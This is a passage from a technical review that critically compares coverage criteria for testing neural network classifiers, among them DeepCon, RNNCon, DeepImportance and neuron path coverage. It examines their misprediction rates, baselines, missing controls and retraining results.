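The results at a threshold of 0.25 were very close to those at 0. At higher thresholds, the generator mostly failed. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but it most naturally means that the generator activated 20% to 30% of the remaining contributions in the LeNet networks and VGG-19 at a threshold of 0.5, and less than 10% at 0.75.

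Zhou and colleagues attribute this to ReLU, because it keeps most contributions on negative weights below a high threshold. They suggest this effect may also explain why ResNet designs omit or move some ReLU functions. But they give no ResNet-50 results at the higher thresholds, so the experiment does not test that idea. The search's focus on raw values, which made it fail in the earlier two-input example, may also be part of the cause.

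The generator misses most of its targets once a tester raises the threshold to avoid saturation, which limits the method's usefulness in practice. Zhou and colleagues report no misprediction rates at thresholds of 0.5 or 0.75, so the evidence about errors comes from low thresholds, where the measure is nearly saturated.

### The comparison with neuron coverage

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also generated tests for uncovered neurons. None of these tests caused a misprediction, and the researchers conclude that contribution coverage offers more chances to expose defects.

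The comparison is extremely lopsided, because the test images had left only 37 neurons uncovered across all five networks:

| Network | Uncovered neurons | Neurons activated | Mispredictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LeNet-4 | 0 | – | – |
| LeNet-5 | 0 | – | – |
| VGG-19 | 22 | 9 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 14 | 8 | 0 |

Neuron coverage produced about 18 tests, and contribution coverage produced about 136,000. The paper's table shows 0% for LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 because the generator had no neurons to target in those networks, not because it tried and failed.

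Eighteen tests without a misprediction do not rule out a moderate error rate. If 15% of such tests caused mispredictions, 18 tests in a row would still produce none about once in 19 attempts. The result is compatible with the 11.44% rate that contribution coverage achieved on LeNet-4.

On the two large networks, however, the difference is too large to be due to chance. None of the 17 neuron tests changed the prediction, while more than 97% of the contribution tests did. The most likely cause is the position of the tests' targets. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 end in softmax, whose outputs are always above 0, so no output neuron can be uncovered at a threshold of 0, and all the uncovered neurons must lie earlier in the network. But almost all the contributions that DeepCon-Gen targeted in these two networks came from the deepest few layers, which Zhou and colleagues give as the reason for the high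 misprediction rates.

The neuron tests are also a weak stand-in for DeepXplore, because they lack its search for disagreement between networks, which pushes it towards errors.

### How much the output-class rule explains

For targets in the output layer, success and misprediction are nearly the same event, because an output neuron counts as activated only if the network predicts its class.

Suppose that the generator pairs seeds and targets at random and that the network classified every seed correctly. With $K$ equally common classes, a seed already belongs to the target's class with probability $1/K$. The other successful tests must change the prediction. If a fraction $q$ of the successful tests targeted the output layer, and $r$ is the misprediction rate for all other targets, the overall rate is

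$$q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q)\,r$$

With output-layer targets only, the rate would be 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. The following comparison uses the layer sizes that reproduce the paper's totals:

| Network | Output layer's share of contributions | Rate if all targets were there | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 99.1% | 90% | 84.21% |
| LeNet-4 | 1.3% | 90% | 11.44% |
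| LeNet-5 | 0.8% | 90% | 20.28% |
| VGG-19 | 3.3% | 99.9% | 99.88% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.3% | 99.9% | 97.24% |

The LeNet results are hard to explain in any other simple way. The three networks have similar designs and classify the same digits, yet LeNet-1's misprediction rate is at least four times that of either other network. LeNet-1 is also the only one without a hidden fully connected layer, so nearly all its contributions enter the output layer. The rule predicts about 34 mispredictions in LeNet-1's 38 tests, and 32 were observed.

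In LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, most contributions enter hidden layers, where success doesn't require a new class. The output layer has only 840 contributions, and about a thousand test images per class could already have covered them. The low misprediction rates confirm that few targets can have been in the output layer. If 90% of output-layer successes change the prediction, LeNet-4's 53 mispredictions mean that at most 59 of its 463 tests were such successes. For LeNet-5, the limit is 49 of 217.

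LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 therefore give the best indication of how often contribution targets produce mispredictions when the definition does not force them. For hidden-layer targets, the rate was at most about 11% in LeNet-4 and 20% in LeNet-5, and it could be close to zero if output-layer targets produced most of the errors.

In VGG-19, about 116 successful tests kept the seed's label, while the rule predicts about 96 if all targets were in the output layer. The output layer holds only 3.3% of all contributions, but Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose deep targets. ResNet-50's rate would fit the rule if about 97% of the successful tests had targeted the output layer.

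This is an inference, because the paper does not list the targets by layer. The paper also states no limit on how much the search may change an image, so large changes might have altered the predictions even for hidden-layer targets. The neuron tests are some evidence against this, because they raised hidden targets in the same large networks without changing any prediction. The number of successes and mispredictions for each layer would settle the question.

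For a target in the output layer, DeepCon-Gen is also very close to an ordinary targeted attack. The search tries to raise the output of the receiving neuron, which in this layer is the probability of the target's class, so it pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class. Success shows that the network is vulnerable to such attacks, but that was well known by 2021, and a tester can show it without measuring coverage.

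### Missing controls

The misprediction rates alone cannot show that uncovered contributions are good targets. One control would be to add random noise to each seed, equal in size to the changes DeepCon-Gen made. Zhou and colleagues do not report the size of those changes, so later testers could not match the noise to them.

A more demanding control would be a direct attack that starts from the same seeds and takes the same number of steps of the same size, but aims only to make the prediction wrong. If it found as many errors, the coverage target would be worth using only if it led to different ones. *DeepCon* reports no such comparison, although *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes earlier work in which a gradient-based method found defects more effectively than a coverage-driven one.

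An experiment on recurrent networks shows how much these controls can affect the conclusions. *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test generator for such networks and compared it with random changes and with a direct attack based on the fast gradient sign method. One of its measures, hidden state coverage, counts how many values in the network's memory become the largest in their group. On a speech-recognition network, tests generated to increase only this measure worsened the transcription in 40% of cases.

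Random noise had the same effect in 40.67% of cases, and the direct attack in 90%. Generating inputs to increase the other measure, cell state coverage, succeeded in 55%. On a network that corrects spelling, the two coverage measures reached 75.00% and 77.78%, slightly above the direct attack's 73.61% and clearly above the 64.58% for random changes. The speech test used only 20 recordings, so its percentages are rough, but a coverage measure can evidently look effective when its result is reported alone and still do no better than noise.

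A fair comparison with neuron coverage would also need equal numbers of tests. A tester could raise the neuron threshold to get more targets, then draw the same number of neuron and contribution targets from comparable layers.

Zhou and colleagues do not report checking the generated images' labels either, although the search can change an image so much that its seed's label no longer applies. For seeds that the network had classified correctly, the misprediction rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of true errors.

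As a further control to test the method's central claim, a tester could run DeepCon-Gen on contributions that the test images had already covered, chosen from the same layers as the uncovered ones. If these targets produced as many errors as the uncovered ones, distinguishing between covered and uncovered contributions would not help find errors. This is plausible because, under the output-class rule, a covered contribution into the neuron for class B also requires the network to predict B.

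Even with all these controls, the number of mispredictions would not give the number of faults. VGG-19's roughly 96,000 mispredictions might come from thousands of separate weaknesses or from one that the search exploited repeatedly.

### Contributions in recurrent networks

RNNCon extends contribution coverage to networks with memory. A recurrent network for MNIST can read an image one column at a time, in 28 steps. After each column, it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, which passes information to the next step. Du and colleagues treat each number in this list as a neuron.

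Their definition has two kinds of contribution. Within a step, a contribution is a neuron's output times the weight of a connection to the next layer, as in DeepCon. Across steps, it is a hidden neuron's output at the previous step times the weight of its connection to itself:

$$C^{t}_{k,j} = u_{k,j}\, h^{t}_{i-1,k} \qquad\qquad C^{t}_{j} = \omega_j\, h^{t-1}_{i,j}$$

Here $t$ is the step, $h^t_{i-1,k}$ is the output of neuron $k$ in layer $i-1$, and $u_{k,j}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in layer $i$. The weight $\omega_j$ links neuron $j$ to itself at the next step. If neuron $j$ outputs 0.5 at step 3 and $\omega_j$ is 0.8, it contributes 0.4 to its own value at step 4. The weights are the same at every step, but each step has its own outputs and therefore its own contributions.

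A contribution counts as activated if its normalised value is above the threshold. RNNCon sets no condition on the receiving neuron and does not trace backward from the predicted class. It can therefore count a strong signal that has no effect on the prediction, whereas DeepCon was designed to avoid counting such signals. The advantage of RNNCon's approach is that activating a contribution never requires a change of class.

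The definition omits most of the memory connections. In an ordinary recurrent layer, every hidden neuron connects to every hidden neuron at the next step, so 128 neurons have 16,384 such connections. The second formula covers only the 128 that link a neuron to itself.

The totals in the paper suggest that the program counted yet another quantity. Du and colleagues tested two common types of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both use gates, small computations that determine how much information to keep or replace. A neuron needs one weighted sum for each gate and one for new content, which makes four in an LSTM and three in a GRU. Each sum has one part from the current input and one from the previous hidden state.

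The paper's one-layer LSTM for MNIST has 128 neurons, followed by layers of 32 and 10. Its reported total of 29,848 contributions is exactly

$$28 \times (4 \times 2 \times 128 + 32 + 10) = 29{,}848$$

The same pattern reproduces the totals for all eight networks in the paper, using 3 instead of 4 for GRUs and 32 steps for the networks that classify film reviews. These totals count sums of products rather than individual products. Counting every connection at every step would give more than 2.2 million contributions in the LSTM layer alone.

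Positive and negative contributions can cancel when they are added. If a neuron receives contributions of 3 and −3, a program that records only their sum gets zero, although both connections carry strong signals. The experiments seem to measure each neuron's total input, which depends on the weights, rather than coverage of individual connections. These measurements are therefore only indirect evidence about contribution coverage as DeepCon defines it.

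### Coverage in the recurrent networks

RNNCon is not consistently stricter than neuron coverage. On one test image, Du and colleagues measured both in the one-layer LSTM:

| Layer | Neuron coverage | Contribution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 99.22% | 83.25% |
| LSTM, 128 neurons | 53.78% | 96.88% |
| Fully connected, 32 neurons | 90.00% | 90% |

They had expected the LSTM layer to score higher than the input layer because it accumulates information over time. It does so under contribution coverage but not under neuron coverage, which they take as a sign that neuron coverage misses part of the network's logic. But RNNCon can count contributions of zero as activated, so the LSTM layer's high score may include connections that carry no signal.

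Du and colleagues also criticize neuron coverage because it fell below its original average after they fed in the generated images, and they conclude that it does not suit stacked recurrent networks. But adding inputs to a test set cannot lower its neuron coverage, so the drop must be in coverage by separate inputs or separate sets. A misleading image that activates fewer neurons than a normal digit is not evidence against the measure.

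A chart of coverage over time helps show how RNNCon guides the search. For one seed, the GRU's update gate had zero coverage of the current input at steps 1 to 4 and 26 to 28, which process the blank columns at the edges of the image. In the altered version, coverage rose at exactly these steps. The generator had raised coverage partly by adding signals to the margins, which Du and colleagues describe as not particularly important to the prediction. This is only one image, but it shows that coverage can grow in a way that has little to do with recognizing digits.

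### RNNCon-Test and its baselines

RNNCon-Test picks an inactive contribution at random and changes the input to raise it. Its objective is the contribution alone:

$$obj(x) = C(x)$$

It needs no caps because no second term competes with the first. Du and colleagues describe the resulting changes as milder and harder to notice than DeepCon-Gen's, but *DeepCon* gives no measurements of DeepCon-Gen's changes, so no published figure supports the claim.

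For text, the generator replaces words with synonyms, or inserts, swaps and deletes words at random until coverage reaches a set level. It cannot follow a gradient directly, because a small change to a word does not produce another word. The edits can change a text's meaning, for instance by deleting "not" from a film review. The reported misprediction rates cover only the MNIST networks.

The main experiment generated one test from each of 500 seeds for each network. Du and colleagues counted a misprediction if the network had classified the seed correctly but gave the altered image a different label. As a baseline, they added small black rectangles to the seeds to imitate stains on a lens:

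| Network | Random contribution targets | Stain baseline | Average change, targets | Average change, stains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer LSTM | 85.6% | 71.0% | 0.334 | 0.002 |
| One-layer LSTM | 84.4% | 72.2% | 0.139 | 0.029 |
| Two-layer GRU | 88.8% | 70.2% | 0.282 | 0.029 |
| One-layer GRU | 84.4% | 79.2% | 0.191 | 0.029 |

The output-class rule cannot explain these rates, because RNNCon has no such rule and the random targets exclude the output layer. In this respect, the experiment is more informative than DeepCon's. It also adds a useful baseline, which shows that most of the mispredictions do not depend on contributions. The stains alone reached rates of 70% to 79%, and targeting contributions added 5 to 19 percentage points.

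That gain came with larger changes to the images, about five to seven times as large for the one-layer networks and even larger for the others. Du and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between the number of mispredictions and the size of the changes. Because the sizes differ so much, the experiment cannot show whether contribution targets would beat stains or random noise of equal size.

Targeting a single layer sometimes helped. The highest misprediction rates for a single layer were 87.2%, 88.6%, 88.2% and 89.2%, in the order of the table. But targeting the fully connected layer of the two-layer LSTM achieved only 71.6%, about the same as the stains. The paper misprints one rate, giving 402 mispredictions in 500 tests as 84.4% instead of 80.4%. It does not report what share of the targets were activated, so a reader cannot tell whether the tests that caused errors also activated the contributions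 they targeted.

### The comparison with RNN-Test

Du and colleagues present RNN-Test as the state of the art and report that RNNCon-Test clearly outperforms it. On the one-layer LSTM with 500 seeds, RNNCon-Test produced 422 mispredictions (84.4%) and RNN-Test produced 348 (69.6%). The average change was 0.139 for RNNCon-Test and 1.740 for RNN-Test, so RNNCon-Test seems to find more errors with much smaller changes.

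RNN-Test picks a step and raises the values that should increase the hidden state while lowering the hidden state itself. This contradiction pushes the network into unusual behaviour. A second term in the objective raises the coverage of the network's states.

The RNNCon paper probably compared results from different networks. In *RNN-Test*, Guo and colleagues report the same three figures for their own LSTM: 348 mispredictions, a rate of 69.6% and an average change of 1.74. Their network had a test accuracy of 96.88%, while Du and colleagues' network averaged 98.76%. An independent run on another network would be unlikely to reproduce all three figures exactly, so the RNNCon paper seems to have copied them. If so, the lead of 14.8 points could reflect differences between the networks or the seeds as well as between the generators.

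The sizes of the changes are even less certain. Both papers use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. This norm is never smaller than the largest change to a single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an average norm of 0.029 means the stains typically changed no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range. Black rectangles that faint would be nearly invisible, and it is hard to believe they made networks with about 99% accuracy mispredict more than 70% of the time.

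The figures are more likely to be on a different scale. For example, if they are root-mean-square changes per pixel, the ordinary L2 norm for a 784-pixel image is 28 times as large, so RNNCon-Test's 0.139 would become 3.9, more than twice RNN-Test's 1.74. The paper does not explain its scale, so checking the claim of smaller changes would require measuring both generators' images with the same code.

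A second comparison uses the one-layer GRU, which Guo and colleagues did not test. Du and colleagues report misprediction rates of 89.20% for RNNCon-Test, using its best layer on this network, and 79.31% for RNN-Test. With random targets, RNNCon-Test reached 84.40%, which cuts its lead from about 10 percentage points to about 5. The RNN-Test rate does not correspond to a whole number out of 500 seeds, so the two rates seem to have different denominators.

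### Retraining on the generated inputs

Finding errors is useful to a developer if it helps to remove them. Du and colleagues added the generated images to the MNIST training set, gave each the label of its seed, and trained the networks for ten more rounds. They started from the existing weights and repeated the retraining ten times. Accuracy rose in all four networks:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain (points) |
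|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer LSTM | 98.72% | 99.17% | 0.45 |
| One-layer LSTM | 98.93% | 99.11% | 0.18 |
| Two-layer GRU | 98.79% | 99.01% | 0.22 |
| One-layer GRU | 98.68% | 99.04% | 0.36 |

A gain of 0.45 points is 45 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. The networks already made few errors, so this is about a third of the two-layer LSTM's remaining mistakes. The cause of the gain is still an open question.

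Ten more rounds of training could have helped without any new images, and 500 seeds can add less than 1% to the training set of 60,000. The experiment did not include a network trained for the extra rounds on the original data alone. The paper does not specify whether the seeds came from the training images or the test images. If they were test images, retraining would use near-copies of the images used to measure the network's accuracy.

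In a separate set of results, the best contribution-guided images led to accuracies of 99.12%, 99.09%, 99.01% and 99.02%, in the order of the table. The stained images used as a baseline led to 99.08%, 99.01%, 99.02% and 99.00%. The largest advantage for the contribution-guided images was 8 images in 10,000, and the stained images did slightly better for the two-layer GRU. The networks' improvement therefore did not depend much on choosing uncovered contributions.

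Du and colleagues recommend choosing retraining images by how little they differ from their seeds and how natural they look as a set. But their filters compare whole sets of images, so they would not remove an individual image whose digit had changed into another. Du and colleagues also find no relationship between contribution coverage and accuracy after retraining.

They recommend using the measure to guide test generation rather than on its own, and to assist neuron coverage rather than replace it. This fits their results, in which either measure could give the higher score depending on the layer, but it is more cautious than the comparison with RNN-Test might suggest.

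### Later use of the generators

There is no known independent replication of DeepCon-Gen or RNNCon-Test. RNNCon is the closest follow-up to DeepCon, but Du and colleagues changed the definition and the type of network, and left a test on convolutional networks for future work. Li and colleagues discuss DeepCon-Gen but did not run it.

Guo and colleagues' survey of coverage-guided testing also lists DeepCon, and defines its coverage as the share of contributions above a threshold. This definition omits the condition that the receiving neuron must be activated. A tester who implemented the measure from it would lose the backward trace and the output-class rule that depends on that trace. The resulting misprediction rates could differ greatly from those in the DeepCon paper, so a replication would have to follow the original definition and report its results layer by layer.

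## Measures that trace contributions to the final decision

A contribution describes the signal between two neurons, so even a large one matters little if the receiving neuron hardly affects the prediction. DeepCon's backward trace addresses this only in part, because its result for each connection is only yes or no. Once a neuron counts as activated, DeepCon compares its incoming contributions only with each other, so the trace continues in the same way from a neuron that barely qualified as from one that determined the prediction. Several other measures track how large the contributions are, using a method developed to explain networks' decisions.

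### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015 to show which pixels of an image contributed to a network's prediction. The method starts with the predicted class's score before softmax and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer. Each neuron's share is called its relevance. The method then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the pixels.

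Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, give the basic rule for a fully connected layer. In the notation used for contributions, the relevance of neuron $h$ is

$$R_h = \sum_j \frac{o_h\, w_{h,j}}{\sum_{g} o_g\, w_{g,j} + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the next layer, the sum in the denominator runs over all neurons $g$ that feed $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction is $h$'s share of the total contribution to $j$. Relevance propagation uses the same products as DeepCon, but divides them by their sum instead of rescaling them by their minimum and maximum. Apart from small effects of $\epsilon$ and biases, the relevance in every layer adds up to the score of the predicted class.

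In the earlier worked example, hidden neurons A, B and C contribute 0.20, 0.26 and 0.30 to class Y, whose score is 0.76. These amounts are also the three neurons' relevance, so contribution and relevance are equal in the last layer. One layer further back, they differ. Input 3 contributes 0.10 to B and 0.16 to C. Suppose that input 1 contributes 0.20 to A, which is half of A's output:

| Connection | Contribution | Share of the receiving neuron's output | Receiving neuron's relevance | Relevance passed back |
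|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to A | 0.20 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Input 3 to B | 0.10 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Input 3 to C | 0.16 | 53% | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Multiplying each contribution by the receiving neuron's weight to Y gives the relevance in the last column. The largest contribution has the least relevance because it goes to A, whose weight to Y is only 0.5, compared with 1.3 for B and 1 for C. In a deeper ReLU network without biases, and with $\epsilon$ at 0, relevance is the contribution times the gradient of the score with respect to the receiving neuron's sum.

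Relevance can be negative, which Bach and colleagues interpret as evidence against the class, whereas DeepCon's normalised values do not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. But relevance traced from one class leaves out contributions to the other classes. In the earlier example, relevance traced from the predicted class Y omits the contribution of −3 that kept the network from predicting class Z.

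### DeepImportance

Gerasimou and colleagues use relevance to choose which neurons a test set should exercise. Their method, DeepImportance, has four steps:

1. Run every training input through the network, propagate relevance back, and add up each neuron's relevance.
2. Choose one layer, normally the last hidden one, and keep its $m$ most relevant neurons.
3. Sort each chosen neuron's outputs on the training data into clusters of similar values. An automatic score sets the number of clusters for each neuron.
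4. Assign each test input to the combination of clusters whose centres are closest to its outputs.

Coverage is the share of possible combinations of clusters that the test set reaches. If one neuron has two clusters and another has three, there are six combinations, and each input covers exactly one.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of neurons. In the experiments, six neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and twelve gave between 4,096 and 69,984. Including all 84 neurons of LeNet-5's last hidden layer, with two clusters each, would give about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$. With 69,984 combinations, MNIST's 10,000 test images could cover at most 14% of them, so a low score may only mean that the test set is small.

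DeepImportance uses relevance only to choose neurons. Its score counts ranges of outputs, as $k$-multisection coverage does, and includes no weights. It also chooses one set of neurons for all classes. With six neurons for ten digits, a neuron that matters greatly for one digit can be left out in favor of one that matters moderately for all of them.

The experiments used the three LeNet networks, a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 with 77.68% accuracy, and Dave-2, which predicts a car's steering angle from camera images. To check the choice of neurons, Gerasimou and colleagues altered up to 10% of each image's pixels, selected by relevance. In LeNet-5, the outputs of the six chosen neurons changed by an average distance of 4.18, compared with 0.93 for six random neurons. This difference supports the choice less than it appears to, because relevance grows with a neuron's output, and neurons with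 large outputs can also change more.

A second experiment compared noise in relevant pixels with noise in random ones. With six neurons, DeepImportance's coverage in LeNet-4 rose from 58.8% to 64.2% after images with random noise were added, and to 65.8% with noise in relevant pixels. Most of the gain thus came from adding noisy images of either type. Neuron coverage and the other baselines were mostly higher with random noise, so DeepImportance responds more to features that the network uses, though only slightly.

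The test most closely related to faults added adversarial examples to the MNIST test images. The results for LeNet-5 were as follows:

| Test set | DeepImportance, six neurons | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Strong neuron activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 47.0% | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| With random noise added | 48.1% | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| With single-step attack | 51.6% | 75.3% | 71.3% |
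| With iterative attack | 51.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| With attack on selected pixels | 49.8% | 75.3% | 21.1% |
| With Carlini and Wagner's attack | 49.8% | 75.3% | 13.8% |

DeepImportance's coverage rose under all four attacks, while neuron coverage rose under only one. Strong neuron activation coverage, which does not use relevance, rose far more than DeepImportance's under two of the attacks, probably because it counts outputs above the training range, while DeepImportance assigns even an extreme output to the nearest cluster. If a neuron's cluster centres are 0.2 and 0.8, DeepImportance treats an output of 5 as 0.8.

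Gerasimou and colleagues conclude that their measure detects misbehaviour effectively, but they already knew which inputs were adversarial and did not use the measure to find new errors. The results show that it is more sensitive than neuron coverage to inputs known to be wrong, without establishing that testing uncovered combinations is a good way to find faults.

### Neuron path coverage

DeepImportance analyzes one layer at a time. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead traces a decision through all layers. In each layer, it selects neurons in descending order of positive relevance until their total relevance exceeds a share $\alpha$ of the predicted class's score. Together, these sets form the input's critical decision path.

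In the worked example, with $\alpha$ at 0.7, the selected neurons must have a total relevance above 0.7 × 0.76 = 0.532. C and B total 0.56, so both are critical and A is not. DeepCon also selects C and B, but it drops A because A's contribution is the smallest, while path coverage drops A because the other two account for enough of the score. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, path coverage would count all three as critical.

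To check that the selected neurons matter, Xie and colleagues set their outputs to zero and counted how often the prediction changed. They then did the same with all the other neurons:

| Network | Images | Average share of neurons in the path | Predictions changed without the path | Predictions changed without the other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
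| 12-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | SVHN | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG-16 | Ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

This is strong evidence that predictions depend on the neurons that relevance identifies, because it comes from changing the network rather than only observing it. The same test would show whether predictions depend as much on DeepCon's activated contributions. The test does not show that unusual paths lead to errors.

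The measure compares each test input's path with those of the training data. Xie and colleagues cluster the training paths of each predicted class and merge each cluster into one typical path, keeping the neurons that are critical for most of the cluster's paths. They define two versions of coverage.

The structural version compares the sets of neurons layer by layer. If $s$ is the input's set in one layer and $\hat s$ is the typical path's set, their similarity is

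$$J(s, \hat s) = \frac{|s \cap \hat s|}{|s \cup \hat s|}$$

This is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The range between 0 and 1 is divided into equal buckets, 200 in the experiments. With $n$ classes, $k$ clusters per class, $L$ layers and $m$ buckets, coverage is

$$SNPC(T) = \frac{\text{number of buckets that the test set hits}}{n \times k \times L \times m}$$

The activation-based version, ANPC, first searches the cluster for the training input whose path is most similar to the test input's. It then measures the distance between the two inputs' neuron outputs along the typical path and divides the range of distances into buckets.

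Despite the name, both versions count buckets rather than distinct paths. Suppose that the typical path contains neurons A and C in one layer. An input whose critical neurons are B and C and an input whose critical neurons are A and B take different paths, but both have a similarity of 1/3 and fall into the same bucket. In a layer of three neurons, the similarity can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1, and 0 belongs to no bucket, so only four of the 200 buckets are reachable. Full coverage may therefore be impossible, as it may be for contributions.

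#### Sensitivity to known errors

To test how the measure responds to errors, Xie and colleagues replaced 1% to 10% of a set of 1,000 benign images with images that the network got wrong. Some of these were ordinary test images, and others were adversarial examples. Every test set had 1,000 images, so size could not explain the results, as it partly could when Gerasimou and colleagues added images to a set.

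The baselines included neuron coverage at four thresholds and a new implementation of DeepImportance. Coverage under both path measures generally rose with the share of errors, and did so more consistently than under the baselines. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5 rose with ordinary errors but not always with adversarial examples. Because the paper rescales each measure's changes to that measure's own range, its charts show how steadily coverage rose but not by how much.

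This result also concerns errors that the researchers already knew about. Even so, path coverage has an advantage over DeepCon because it keeps some of the information that made activated connections useful for detecting adversarial examples. If a network labels a dog as a cat, path coverage compares the photograph with typical paths for cats, and an unusually low similarity can fill a new bucket. DeepCon makes no such comparison because it pools the connections of all classes.

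#### Correlation with varied predictions

Xie and colleagues also tested whether coverage rises when a test set's predictions are spread more evenly over the classes. They generated between 48 and 171 test sets for each of four networks. For sets of 500 images, the structural version had an average correlation of 0.871 with the spread of predictions, compared with 0.227 for DeepImportance. For sets of 100, the averages were 0.612 and 0.298, and neuron coverage averaged between −0.10 and 0.07, depending on the threshold.

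Much of this correlation may follow from how the measure is defined. Each class has its own buckets, and an input can reach only those of its predicted class. If a ten-class network gives every image in a test set the same label, the set can cover at most 10% of the buckets. A high correlation is useful to a tester who wants varied predictions, but it is not independent evidence that the measure finds faults.

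The figures for the activation-based version are less certain. The paper reports average correlations of 0.601 and 0.893 for the two set sizes, but the correlations it lists for the four networks average 0.303 and 0.493.

### Distance from the behaviour seen in training

Path coverage partly measures how unusual an input is, and other measures are designed mainly to do this. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes structural criteria, which count elements of a network, from non-structural criteria, which measure how much the network's behaviour on a test input differs from its behaviour on the training data. This difference is called surprise adequacy.

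Earlier surprise measures treat all the neurons in a layer alike. In *Neuron importance-aware coverage analysis for deep neural network testing*, Guo, Tao and Huang (2024) first add up each neuron's contribution to the final decision over the training set, then measure surprise only on the important neurons. According to Kim and colleagues, this measure estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality of these neurons' outputs, which is how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. The dimension is 1 if doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, and 2 if it quadruples the number. Inputs away from the usual patterns tend to have higher values.

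The measure gives every input a score. Two coverage criteria measure how much of the score range a test set reaches. A tester can also use the scores to label the most surprising images first.

In experiments on image datasets, the score identified error-revealing inputs with up to 14.7% better accuracy than existing non-structural measures. The comparison did not include neuron coverage, which is a structural measure. Guo, Tao and Huang also report that their two coverage criteria were more sensitive than state-of-the-art criteria to both natural errors and adversarial examples.

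Of the studies so far in this section, this one comes closest to showing a practical benefit, because a score that separates wrong predictions from right ones can save labelling effort. But finding errors in an existing pool of images is a different task from generating new images that cause errors.

### Weighted features in a Bayesian network

In *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2023), a group led from the University of Liverpool, assign importance to features rather than to neurons or connections. They compress the outputs of three chosen layers into two to five features per layer, each a weighted combination of neuron outputs. They then divide each feature's range into intervals and build a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables that record how likely each interval is, given the features of the preceding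 chosen layer.

To estimate a feature's importance, they disturb its values and measure how far the probabilities in the tables move. They scale the results so that the weights $w_f$ of all features add up to 1. The weighted coverage is then

$$WFCov(T) = \sum_f w_f \times \frac{\text{intervals of } f \text{ that the test set covers}}{\text{all intervals of } f}$$

An interval counts as covered if its probability under the test set is at least a small minimum. A second measure does the same for combinations of intervals in successive layers, to capture how features depend on each other.

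Unlike relevance, which is a share of the neural network's score, this importance describes an effect on the Bayesian network's tables. In *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, Alshareef (2023) looked for a link to predictions by extending the Bayesian network to predict the class. Disturbing different features changed the extended network's accuracy by different amounts. This supports weighting the features unequally, but the test was of the simplified model, not the original neural network.

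The main experiments compared weighted with unweighted coverage on a Fashion-MNIST network, which classifies pictures of clothing, and a CIFAR-10 network. These experiments did not include neuron coverage. The researchers used DeepConcolic to generate tests for uncovered intervals, starting from 10 or 100 correctly classified images.

Weighted coverage usually reached higher final values, which Alshareef and colleagues present as an improvement. However, the weights alone can raise the score. Suppose two features have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a test set covers all of the first feature's intervals and 40% of the second's. That test set has 82% weighted coverage but 70% unweighted coverage.

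In the one run for which the paper lists the tests, the unweighted target led to 25 new tests and one adversarial example, while the weighted target led to 27 new tests and three adversarial examples. A difference of two adversarial examples in a single run is too small to show that weighting finds more errors. In the thesis, Alshareef claims only that weighting did not make the method less effective at finding adversarial examples.

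### Causal relationships between neurons

Kim and colleagues' 2026 review also describes Causal Coverage, which uses statistical independence tests to capture causal relationships between neurons. These tests can show whether two neurons' outputs remain related after accounting for other neurons. Showing that one neuron affects another requires further assumptions, because both may respond to the same pattern in an image. Setting a neuron to zero, as Xie and colleagues did, tests its effect more directly, but may put the network into a state that no real input produces.

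### Local and decision-level weighting compared

None of the studies of DeepImportance, path coverage, importance-aware surprise or weighted features compares its measure with DeepCon. Their definitions still show what a tester would gain and lose by changing from one to another:

| Measure | What it counts | Training data needed | Main work for each test input | Use as a gradient target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
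| DeepCon | Connections | No | Prediction and backward trace | Possible, but a rising value may not activate the contribution |
| DeepImportance | Combinations of output clusters | Yes | Prediction and comparison with cluster centres | Straightforward |
| Path coverage, structural | Ranges of similarity to training paths | Yes | Prediction, relevance and comparison of paths | Unsuitable, because similarity changes in jumps |
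| Path coverage, activation-based | Ranges of distance from training outputs | Yes | The same, plus a search for a similar training input | Possible if that training input stays fixed |
| Importance-aware surprise | Ranges of surprise scores | Yes | Prediction and comparison with training outputs | Possible if the neighbours stay fixed |
| Weighted features | Intervals of compressed features | Yes | Prediction and updated probability tables | Possible, though the published tool uses linear programming |

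#### Cost

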